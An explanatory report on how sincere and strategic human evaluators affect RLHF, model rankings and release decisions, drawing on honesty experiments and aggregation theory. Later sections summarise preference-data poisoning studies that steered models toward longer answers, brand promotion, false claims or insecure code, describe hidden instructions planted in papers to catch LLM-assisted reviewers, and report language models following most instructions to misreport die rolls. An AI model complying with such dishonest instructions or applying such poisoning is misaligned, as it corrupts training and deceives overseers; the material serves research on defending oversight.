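# Human oversight when some evaluators are sincere and others are strategic

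## The kinds of evaluator and the mechanisms that rely on them

Developers of AI systems use human judgments to decide how a model should behave, how it compares with its rivals and whether it is fit for release. An evaluator, also called a rater, labeler or annotator, is a person whose rating, comparison or vote feeds into one of those decisions. Sincere evaluators report what they think, while strategic evaluators report whatever earns them the most or pushes the result their way, and the developer usually does not know which evaluators are which. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing training methods typically assume honest feedback. How well oversight works without that assumption depends on what evaluators can gain by misreporting and on how the developer combines their reports.

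### Where human judgments enter

The best-known use of evaluators is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. Evaluators also rate single outputs, for example by scoring harmfulness on a 100-point scale. After training, they judge the finished model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual measure as a win rate, which is how often human raters or a specialized judge model favor one model's answers over another's.

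Members of the public also evaluate models. On Arena, a website that began as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023, visitors see answers from two anonymous models side by side and pick the better one. They had submitted more than 10 million of these judgments by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Arena makes its money by selling AI labs and other companies analytics drawn from the site's users. It tells visitors that their votes directly shape its ranking of models. In an earlier message, when it was called LMArena, the company also said that users' preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. Anyone with a stake in a particular model therefore has a reason to care how people vote.

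A developer or regulator can also ask a panel of reviewers to score a system before release and let the scores settle the matter.

### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF starts from a model that has learned to predict text from a large corpus and that the developer has usually fine-tuned on sample answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the rest of the process into four steps:

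1. Evaluators rank or compare several of the model's answers.
2. Where more than one person judged the same answers, the developer combines the verdicts, for example by majority.
3. The developer trains a reward model, a function that scores any answer and so predicts which answers evaluators would prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

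*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the evaluator preferred that answer. A comparison like this shows which answer the evaluator preferred but not by how much, so the third step needs a rule that links choices to scores.

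The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Liu and colleagues point out that only the difference between rewards matters, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the evaluator perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks whichever answer looks better. They also assume that the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution.

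In training, the developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose ten evaluators compare the same two answers and six prefer A. If all ten vote for the answer they prefer, those votes alone imply that A's reward is higher than B's by ln(6/4), or about 0.41. If two of the six have a reason to vote for B instead, the estimated difference becomes ln(4/6), or about −0.41, and training pushes the model toward B. The formula has no term for motive, so a vote for the lower-scoring answer counts as an error of perception whether the evaluator misread the answer or lied about it.

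In the fourth step, the developer usually trains the model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's behavior moves away from that of the fine-tuned model it started from. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model rather than improve. The penalty limits how much a misleading reward can change the model's behavior, but it does not correct the reward.

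Some newer methods change parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, so any flaws in them carry over to the trained model. In other methods, a language model ranks the answers, which costs much less than human feedback. Coyne notes that people still choose the principles the ranking model applies, and in one variant a representative outside body chooses them.

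### A panel of ten

Suppose ten reviewers score a system's safety from 0 to 10, and the developer releases the system if the average is at least 6. Their honest scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 5.4, so the developer does not release the system. If the three highest scorers each report 10 instead, the average rises to 6.2 and the developer releases the system, although six of the ten reviewers think it falls short.

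An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many reports into one score, ranking or trained model. The panel's rule is to take the average and apply the bar at 6. Economists call the whole arrangement a mechanism. *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) defines a mechanism as the messages each person may send plus a function from those messages to an outcome. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose such rules so that people who pursue their own ends still reveal what the designer needs to know.

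Economists predict what people will do under a given rule by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. Say that the four reviewers with honest scores of 6 or more want release and the other six oppose it. With three scores of 10 and seven honest ones, any of the six opponents can block release by lowering their own score by three points, which brings the average down to 5.9. So the inflated result would not be an equilibrium if all ten reviewers were strategic. The three exaggerators succeed because the other seven report honestly. If all six opponents dropped to 0, the average would be only 4.0 even if the four supporters all gave 10.

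Honest reporting by all ten is also an equilibrium here, since none of the four who want release can raise the average to 6 without help from at least one of the others.

### Kinds of evaluator

The reviewers who inflate their scores and the reviewers who do not respond differ in what would make them change a report.

| Evaluator | What they report | What would change the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Their real judgment, whatever the incentives | New evidence or further thought |
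| Partially honest | The truth, unless a lie brings a better outcome for them | A chance to gain by lying |
| Reward-seeking | Whatever earns the most pay for the least effort | A different pay rule |
| Agenda-driven | Whatever moves the final result their way | A rule under which the lie no longer helps |
| Adversarial | Anything, possibly in concert with others | No incentive the designer can offer |

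Reward-seeking and agenda-driven evaluators are both strategic because they choose the report that best serves their own goal. Wanting a particular result does not by itself make someone strategic, since a sincere reviewer may hope for release and still report a 5.

Dutta and Sen introduced the partially honest evaluator, who strictly prefers telling the truth whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good as lying would. The panel shows how weak this preference is. If the two reviewers with honest scores of 7 both report 10, the average is exactly 6.0 even when the third reports an honest 8. A partially honest reviewer in the third seat tells the truth, because exaggerating would not improve the outcome. The same person would lie in either of the other two seats, because an honest 7 would leave the average at 5.9. A sincere reviewer reports truthfully in every seat. Dutta and Sen remark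 that a very strong preference for truth could make the theory of mechanism design trivial, which is one reason economists have concentrated on the weaker kind. Experiments are needed to find out how many people are honest in either sense.

Evaluators who seek rewards often rush. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, mention workers who earn a fixed sum per task and hurry through without the effort each task needs. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives an example from classrooms where students grade one another. Under one scoring rule, a student who wanted only to finish quickly, and did not care what grade anyone received, could give every piece of work 80% and earn an accuracy score of 96% as a grader.

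The agenda-driven evaluator cares about the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labelers who misreport their preferences to amplify narratives they favor. Such a person can be patient and careful, and may pass every check on effort. An adversarial evaluator may want the same outcome, or may only want to wreck the process. Unlike an agenda-driven evaluator, who stops lying once it no longer helps, an adversary has outside reasons to lie that payments and rules do not affect. Mathematicians use the adversary as a worst case because a guarantee that holds for any possible report also holds for a self-interested one.

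### Carelessness, error and honest disagreement

Sincere evaluators can also produce bad data, sometimes the same data as strategic ones. For example, two evaluators might give every answer the same middling score in the last hour of a shift, one because she has worked out that this score passes the checks and saves reading, and the other because he is exhausted. Since their data are identical, an overseer can tell them apart only by changing their working conditions. If they are paid for accuracy instead of volume, the strategic evaluator starts to read again, while the tired one still needs a break. This test is imperfect, because better pay can also make a tired person try harder.

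There is also no sharp line between carelessness and having no opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no stable view on. The effect on AI data is large and does not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

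A mistaken evaluator sincerely reports a false belief. Such evaluators are harder to classify when their interests have shaped the belief. Suppose a reviewer owns shares in the developer, has convinced herself that its system is safe, and scores it 8. If she would give the same score in private with nothing to gain or lose, she is sincere, however poor her judgment. Evidence may change her mind, but a rule that removes the gain from lying will not, because she is not lying.

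Evaluators who honestly disagree with the majority are the easiest to mistake for strategic ones. An evaluator who always votes for the warmer answer, when most others prefer the more informative one, might be trying to skew the model. She might also take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, a reading that Ghafouri and colleagues list alongside "informative" and "actionable". Consistency checks can't distinguish these cases, because she would vote the same way every time in both. The difference is whether she would still vote that way if her vote could not affect the model, which developers can rarely find out.

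Screening can therefore remove the wrong people. Coyne recounts that researchers working on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a screen rejects careless raters, but also anyone who understood the task and disagreed with the researchers that often.

### False assessments and misreported preferences

Whether disagreement counts as error depends on whether the developer asked for assessments or preferences. An assessment is a claim about how things are, such as that an answer is true or a system is safe. A preference states what the evaluator wants. Coyne similarly distinguishes annotators who supply evidence about some fact from annotators who have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. For example, a developer could ask the first group, "Given what you know, is this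 output true?" and the second, "Should the system be able to produce this output?" Coyne also describes a third role, in which annotators act as an extension of the designers and answer as the designers would.

A developer can catch false assessments with gold questions, tasks whose right answer is already known, but this doesn't work for false preferences because there is no known right answer to check them against. Coyne advises against gold labels where annotators act as representatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues study misreported preferences, where each labeler has a true reward function but may answer every comparison as though they held a different one in order to steer the trained model.

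Real tasks often mix the two. The panel asked for an assessment of safety, and three reviewers gave a false one because of a preference about release. Instructions can also be unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Until the developer decides which standard applies, it is unclear what would count as a truthful report.

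### Four ways to model the crowd

Schoenebeck and colleagues classify research on collecting information from crowds by the kinds of participants in the crowd. If everyone is honest, noise is the only obstacle, and the task reduces to statistical inference. A typical example is fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to comparisons.

Researchers in robust learning study groups that mix honest evaluators with adversaries. They let an adversary control a fixed share of the reports and set them to anything, then prove how close an estimate can stay to the truth. Some RLHF studies follow this approach and let the adversary flip a fraction of the preference labels. As Schoenebeck and colleagues note, researchers in this area do not consider how the remaining data were obtained; they implicitly assume the data came from honest people.

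Mechanism design usually assumes that everyone is strategic. Most voting theory makes this assumption, and so does peer prediction, which is used when nobody can check the right answer and pays evaluators by how informative their reports are about other evaluators' reports. Earlier peer-prediction schemes offer no guarantees when some participants are adversarial. Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore design payments for a crowd of strategic and adversarial participants, but they leave honest participants to future work.

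A mix of sincere and strategic evaluators falls between these four. A designer could treat the strategic ones as adversaries, and the guarantees of robust learning would apply as long as there were few enough of them. But the designer would then give up any chance of influencing people who would respond to better pay or a better rule. The designer could instead treat everyone as strategic, but this ignores the people who tell the truth without any incentive. On the panel of ten, their honesty lets three inflated scores decide the vote. In the setting that Dutta and Sen study, honesty helps the designer, because one partially honest person among three or more greatly widens the range of goals that a mechanism can achieve, even if the designer doesn't know who that person is.

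## How many people report honestly when lying pays

A developer who relies on honest evaluators needs to know how many people stay honest when a lie would pay and nobody could catch them. Economists and psychologists often study this with an experiment that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns money in proportion to the report, for example $1 for a one and $6 for a six. The experimenter can't tell whether any one participant lied, but honest reports average about 3.5, so if a large group averages 4.2, some of its members almost certainly lied.

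Suppose 100 participants each toss a coin in private, and those who report heads win a prize while those who report tails win nothing. If 75 report heads, about 50 of them probably tossed heads, so about 25 of the 50 who tossed tails lied. Nobody can tell what those who tossed heads would have done after tossing tails, because reporting truthfully already won them the prize.

### Results from 90 studies

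Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies of this kind. More than 44,000 people in 47 countries took part, including students, bankers and nuns. To compare dice, coins and draws from an urn, Abeler and colleagues put all the reports on a common scale. For a report that pays at least the honest average, the formula is

standardized report = (payoff − average honest payoff) / (highest payoff − average honest payoff)

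On a scale where a group of honest people averages 0 and a group in which everyone claims the maximum averages 1, the average across the studies was 0.234. For a die roll that pays $1 per point, that is an average claim of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 for honest people and $6 for people who care only about money. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

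Higher stakes made little difference. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the standardized report by no more than 0.005 in either direction. Participants who reported repeatedly claimed less, so practice did not increase lying.

The figure of 0.234 could mean that 23% of people claimed the maximum and everyone else was honest, or that more people lied by smaller amounts, so it doesn't measure the share of people who lied. Small lies were common. In almost every experiment with six outcomes, participants reported the second-highest outcome more than a sixth of the time, although a liar who cared only about money would have claimed the highest.

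### Being honest and looking honest

People might tell the truth because they dislike lying, don't want others to think they lied, or follow what others do. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate these motives.

In one experiment, participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope and reported its value. For one group 10% of the chips were worth £10, and for another 60% were. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each would draw £4. Only 80 people in the first group and 43 in the second reported £4, so the share of people who lied after drawing £4 rose from about 39% to 67%. Lying earned an extra £6 in both groups, so a dislike of lying itself can't explain the change. The change suggests that participants cared about looking honest, because a claim of £10 is less suspicious when most people really draw £10.

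Another experiment changed participants' beliefs about how many other people had claimed £10. Some participants imagined results in which few had, and some imagined results in which many had. On average, the first group estimated that 41% of people had really claimed £10, and the second group estimated 62%. When the participants then drew chips themselves, 55% of the first group and 49% of the second claimed £10, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants showed no sign of copying the lies they expected from others, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 percentage points or more.

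The researchers also ran a version in which they could later check whether participants had lied, but could not link the results to names. A computer drew a number from 1 to 10, and participants were supposed to take that many £1 coins from an envelope. They overclaimed significantly less than when the draw was private. Nobody took fewer coins than they had drawn, and about 60% of the liars took all ten.

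Of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest fitted all the results. They give a simple version:

utility = r − cL − θΛ(r)

Here r is both the report and the payoff, L is 1 if the person lied and 0 otherwise, and Λ(r) is the share of liars among people who report r. The parameter c measures how much the person minds lying, and θ measures how much they mind looking like a liar. With c = 3 and θ spread evenly between 0 and 12, the model closely matches the die-roll data. In this model, about 37% of the people who report a six are lying, as are 15% of those who report a five and none of those who report a lower number.

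In the model, the same person can lie after one roll and be honest after the next. For someone who rolls a one, telling the truth is worth 1, claiming a six is worth 3 − 0.37θ, and claiming a five is worth 2 − 0.15θ. They claim a six if θ is below about 4.5 and a five if θ is between 4.5 and 6.7. Above 6.7, no lie is better than the truth. After rolling a three, nobody gains by lying, because a false six is worth at most 3.

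### Estimates of the share of liars

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 565 experiments with about 44,000 participants. It estimates how many people lied at all. Besides die rolls and coin flips, the experiments include games in which one player can mislead another about which option pays more, and puzzles that participants score themselves.

| Task | Estimated share who lied |
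|---|---|
| Misleading another player | 51% |
| Die roll | 52%, an upper bound |
| Self-scored puzzles | 48% |
| Coin flip | 30% |

These averages are uncertain because Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all the measures. For coin flips, correcting for the bias lowers the estimate further. People lied about as often on the puzzles as on the dice, but they told smaller lies, with standardized reports averaging 17% for puzzles and 30% for dice. This may be because hardly anyone can honestly solve every puzzle, so a perfect score looks suspicious.

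Personal traits did not predict lying very well. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, 42% of men and 38% of women lied, and the likelihood of lying fell from about 47% at age 20 to 35% at age 60. A developer who screened evaluators by age or sex would exclude many honest people and still admit many liars.

The setting made more difference. After controlling for other factors, Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratories. It was 11 points higher on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, than among students. Higher rewards also led to more lying in some tasks. In the games where one player could mislead another, each extra dollar at stake raised the share of false messages by one point. Developers who hire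 evaluators through online platforms should therefore not assume that these evaluators will be as honest as the average participant in these experiments.

### Two types or a continuum

Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, proposed that people either never lie or lie whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie brings. They could not rule out this hypothesis using data from an earlier deception experiment or from similar experiments of their own. If the hypothesis is right, once someone prefers the outcome of lying, the exact size of their gain and of the other person's loss may not affect the decision. According to *Information Asymmetry and Deception*, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2007) also found one group that preferred the truth and another that cared only about material rewards.

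The first kind of person is a sincere evaluator. A person of the second kind resembles Dutta and Sen's partially honest evaluator if that person tells the truth whenever a lie would gain them nothing. If the hypothesis were true, a developer would need to know only how many people there were of each kind.

The chip experiment is hard to reconcile with two fixed types, at least if people care only about the money. The lie gained £6 in both groups, yet the share who told it rose from 39% to 67%. People who claim a five when a six would pay more don't fit either type. However, Hurkens and Kartik studied a choice between telling the truth and lying, which left little room for partial lies. Comparing two AI answers is also an either-or choice, so two types may describe it fairly well. But someone who scores answers from 0 to 100 can exaggerate a little, as die-rollers do.

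Some people who appear never to lie may have reasons other than an aversion to lying. In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated an experiment in which both players earned more if the second guessed a die roll wrongly. Many of the first players still sent a true message. When he asked them about it, the vast majority said they hadn't expected their partner to follow the message. He then designed two experiments to detect a pure aversion to lying and found no evidence of one.

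Other people may be honest because they expect lies to fail. In the experiments in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), participants recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly believed that their true messages would be more convincing. Most participants who had to persuade someone told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie, but most of those who didn't have to persuade anyone lied. Evaluators who click on the better of two answers don't usually have to persuade anyone, so this reason for honesty may not apply to them.

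### Passing the work to a language model

Someone who rolls a die can see the result without effort, but an evaluator has to read and think before having anything to report. A reward-seeking evaluator can avoid that work by asking a language model for the answer. Whether this matters depends on the task, but if a developer wants people's own judgments, an evaluator who submits the model's answer is misreporting what they think.

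*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early study of Mechanical Turk workers who summarized texts, estimated that they had used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries, according to The Decoder's article *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The survey does not show how many workers did so. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform for online work, said that they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey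 itself.

The researchers most often spotted AI use by its writing style or by unusually fast answers. A rating or a choice between two outputs has no writing style, so developers may find AI use harder to detect in those tasks. Retraction Watch described a study in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that found very little sign of AI agents on nearly all the survey platforms people use. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where bots appeared to have produced 16% of the data. Their answers were so poor that the study's researchers suspected the bots were older, scripted ones. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer may be harder to notice than a bot.

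Delegation can also make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls for one cent per point. Participants saw each roll on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them.

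| How the participant reported | Share classed as honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they can get the result they want without explicitly asking for a lie.

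The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so someone who chose a setting at random would count as dishonest six times out of seven. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reports instead. An evaluator who asks an assistant to finish a batch of ratings quickly may be in a similar position to the people who used the dial, since the assistant can make up judgments without the evaluator asking it to.

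Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models responded to instructions to cheat fully. Without added warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of these instructions in the die-roll task and Llama 3.3 followed 79%, though newer models may behave differently. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% across this task and one on tax evasion, even though refusing cost them money. Of the warnings tested, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best.

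### Reviewers and competing peers

Scientific peer review offers evidence from experts who have promised to do the work themselves. The International Conference on Machine Learning let its 2026 reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited use. It assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers used a language model anyway, in a total of 795 reviews.

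The organizers caught them by adding hidden instructions to each paper. Normally only a language model would read these instructions, which asked it to include two phrases the organizers drew at random from a list of 170,000. A person checked every match, and the organizers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use language models, so the rate among reviewers under the ban was higher. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may have caught only the most careless cases, since reviewers could remove the hidden text or edit the model's answer, and the trick was publicly known for most of the review period. They draw no conclusion about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. Still, the case shows that even experts who agree to a rule sometimes break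 it when doing so saves work.

Many reviewers have their own papers under review. If places are limited, they can gain by giving their competitors lower scores, so they have the same kind of motive as an agenda-driven evaluator. *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested the effect of competition on participants who created images and reviewed one another's work. Competition made the images more varied but also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement among reviewers.

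*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2021) presents a statistical test for detecting whether people rank their peers dishonestly to improve their own position. The test detected manipulation well in data from an experiment that gave participants a reason to manipulate their rankings. People who compare AI models face a similar temptation if they work for a company that makes one of the models.

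### Sincere answers that carry little information

Die-roll experiments measure whether people report a fact they know, but an evaluator may have no comparable fact to report. Ghafouri and colleagues describe people who answer without any stable view and others who form an opinion only when asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three exchanges in which a model answered "Hello" with a standard greeting. Another scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

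The researchers then examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange different ratings. They judged that 25 showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, four came from problems with the task, and one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. These numbers don't show how common each kind is among annotators in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also had to infer what an annotator was thinking from the content and the scores.

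Careless or strategic evaluators who click without reading could produce the same inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut cases consistently, and that they vary with the wording and type of content, which careless clicking alone would not explain. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistencies, but this evidence doesn't rule out evaluators who make an effort only where they expect a check.

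An unstable preference can still carry some information. If an annotator prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. The greeting's scores of 10, 50 and 100 provide no comparable information. The annotator may be sincere in both cases, so removing every liar would still leave a developer with some uninformative ratings. But a strategic evaluator can give very informative ratings if careful work is the best way to get paid.

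Developers can check for uninformative answers by asking some questions twice, and they can let annotators say they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which answers changed dramatically once "I don't know" was an option.

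## What a strategic minority can do to pooled feedback

Strategic feedback can change which answer ranks first when a developer pools evaluations, whereas uninformative feedback makes the results less clear. This is partly because a vote affects more than the two answers it compares. Bradley-Terry rewards form a single scale, so a vote for C over A lowers A's reward and may let B overtake it. An evaluator who wants B to win can therefore help it by lying about a pair that doesn't include B.

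### The Borda count inside preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning puts options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it.

The Bradley-Terry and Borda methods agree because both depend on each option's total number of wins. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards predict exactly as many wins for each option as it had, so the option with the most wins gets the highest reward, whichever rivals it beat. Borda points also count wins, since an evaluator who ranks A, B, C has in effect voted for A over B, A over C and B over C.

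Suppose three sincere evaluators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two others honestly prefer B, A, C. First place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets none. The two who prefer B already rank it first, so they can't raise its score, but they can lower A's by ranking it below C, the answer they like least.

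| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two supporters of B report B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| The three supporters of A then report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

B wins in the second row even though the two strategic evaluators compared A and B truthfully and lied only about A and C. Three of the five reports still favor A over B, and three favor A over C, so a rule that picks the option with a majority against every rival would choose A. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to the same reports puts B about 0.31 above A. The reward model would then predict that evaluators choose B over A 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%.

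The trick works because the other three evaluators are sincere. If they retaliated by ranking B last, A would win again, but C would come within a point of winning even though all five like it least.

Misreporting under this rule doesn't necessarily make the result worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The comparisons show that most users prefer other content, but not how much more the grant matters to the students who need it. If those students exaggerated their rankings to keep the information in, they would be strategic evaluators, and their misreporting might improve the chatbot.

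The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score. In practice, evaluators often see only two answers to a prompt, and the reward model has to generalize from one prompt to another. Working out how a lie will affect such a model is harder than adding up points for three options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of systems that learn from many people's preferences.

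### Corrupted comparisons in training data

Computer scientists study deliberate misreporting mainly as data poisoning, in which an attacker puts corrupted comparisons into a developer's training data. The attacker may flip the verdicts on existing comparisons, which any evaluator could do with their own. Or the attacker may add new comparisons along with the answers being compared, which takes more access than most evaluators have.

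Early experiments showed that a small share of corrupted data could be enough to change a model's behavior. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which would cost users more if they paid by length. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize organizations such as Coca-Cola and Planned Parenthood.

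Later researchers tested other goals. *SAFER* (2025) targeted a reward model's ability to judge safety. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used corrupted data to make a model's attitude to AI more negative. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the model's answers.

| Study | Share corrupted | Model | Main effect |
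|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% of verdicts flipped | LLaMA-7B | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6% of comparisons | FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded |
| *SAFER* | 0.5% to 5% of verdicts flipped | A reward model | Worse judgments of safety |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% of 2,000 ratings | Zephyr-7B | Choice of a false claim rose from 5% to 65% |
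| *BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% of comparisons | Pythia and Qwen | Intended behavior in 30% and 7% of tests |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the share of answers with the intended message kept rising during training and reached at least 10%. In 10 of the 12 attempts to make the model promote something, the model promoted it in at least 95% of its answers. Attempts to make it criticize something were less successful. The corrupted reward models predicted ordinary human preferences as well as clean ones did, at about 72% accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the corruption.

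The attacker in that study had also corrupted the sample answers used for fine-tuning. When a clean reward model was used to choose among the corrupted model's answers, it seldom picked the promotional ones unless they were already in the majority. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by taking the sample answers and the reward model's training data from different sources.

The effect of corrupted verdicts depends heavily on which ones the attacker corrupts. In *SAFER*, random flips hardly changed the reward model, while the same number of targeted flips damaged its judgments of safety and, at some levels, left its judgments of ordinary conversation about as good as before. Wang and colleagues compared their chosen flips with flips picked at random from those that favored longer answers. The random flips lengthened the answers to only 57% of prompts and raised the share of harmful answers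 from 7% to 14%, compared with 10% for the chosen flips.

Reward-seeking evaluators who click at random should steer a model much less than the same number of agenda-driven ones. But if reward-seeking evaluators all save time in the same way, such as by always picking the longer answer because it looks more thorough, they would push the model in one direction without coordinating.

Newer models are not reliably safer. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found that larger ones did not always resist corrupted data better, and that the size of the effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of corrupted data. The gap between Pythia and Qwen in the 2026 experiment shows how much the result can depend on the model. According to *BenchDoor Attacks*, both figures were limited because the preference the models learned from the corrupted comparisons only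 partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Many developers train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public as well as on paid comparisons. Hillel and colleagues tested whether one user could teach a model something false through these ratings alone. The user in their experiments could not write the model's answers or otherwise alter the training data.

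After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. But the model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed in either case.

When the researchers asked open questions on these two subjects, the model usually answered as it would have before, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were corrupted. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were corrupted, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote. With 10% of 2,000 ratings corrupted, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

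Most of the experiments used a training method that learns from single ratings. With direct preference optimization, the effect for the invented animal shrank to 11% on the two-option test and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the method, but the drop suggests that the method matters a good deal.

Hillel and colleagues' most worrying result is that the success of the false financial news depended mainly on the number of corrupted ratings and much less on their share of the total. With 100 corrupted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They think this is because the corrupted ratings all push the same way, while ratings on other subjects have little bearing on the false claim. If so, a developer who wants to protect a narrow topic needs more honest feedback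 on that topic rather than more feedback in general.

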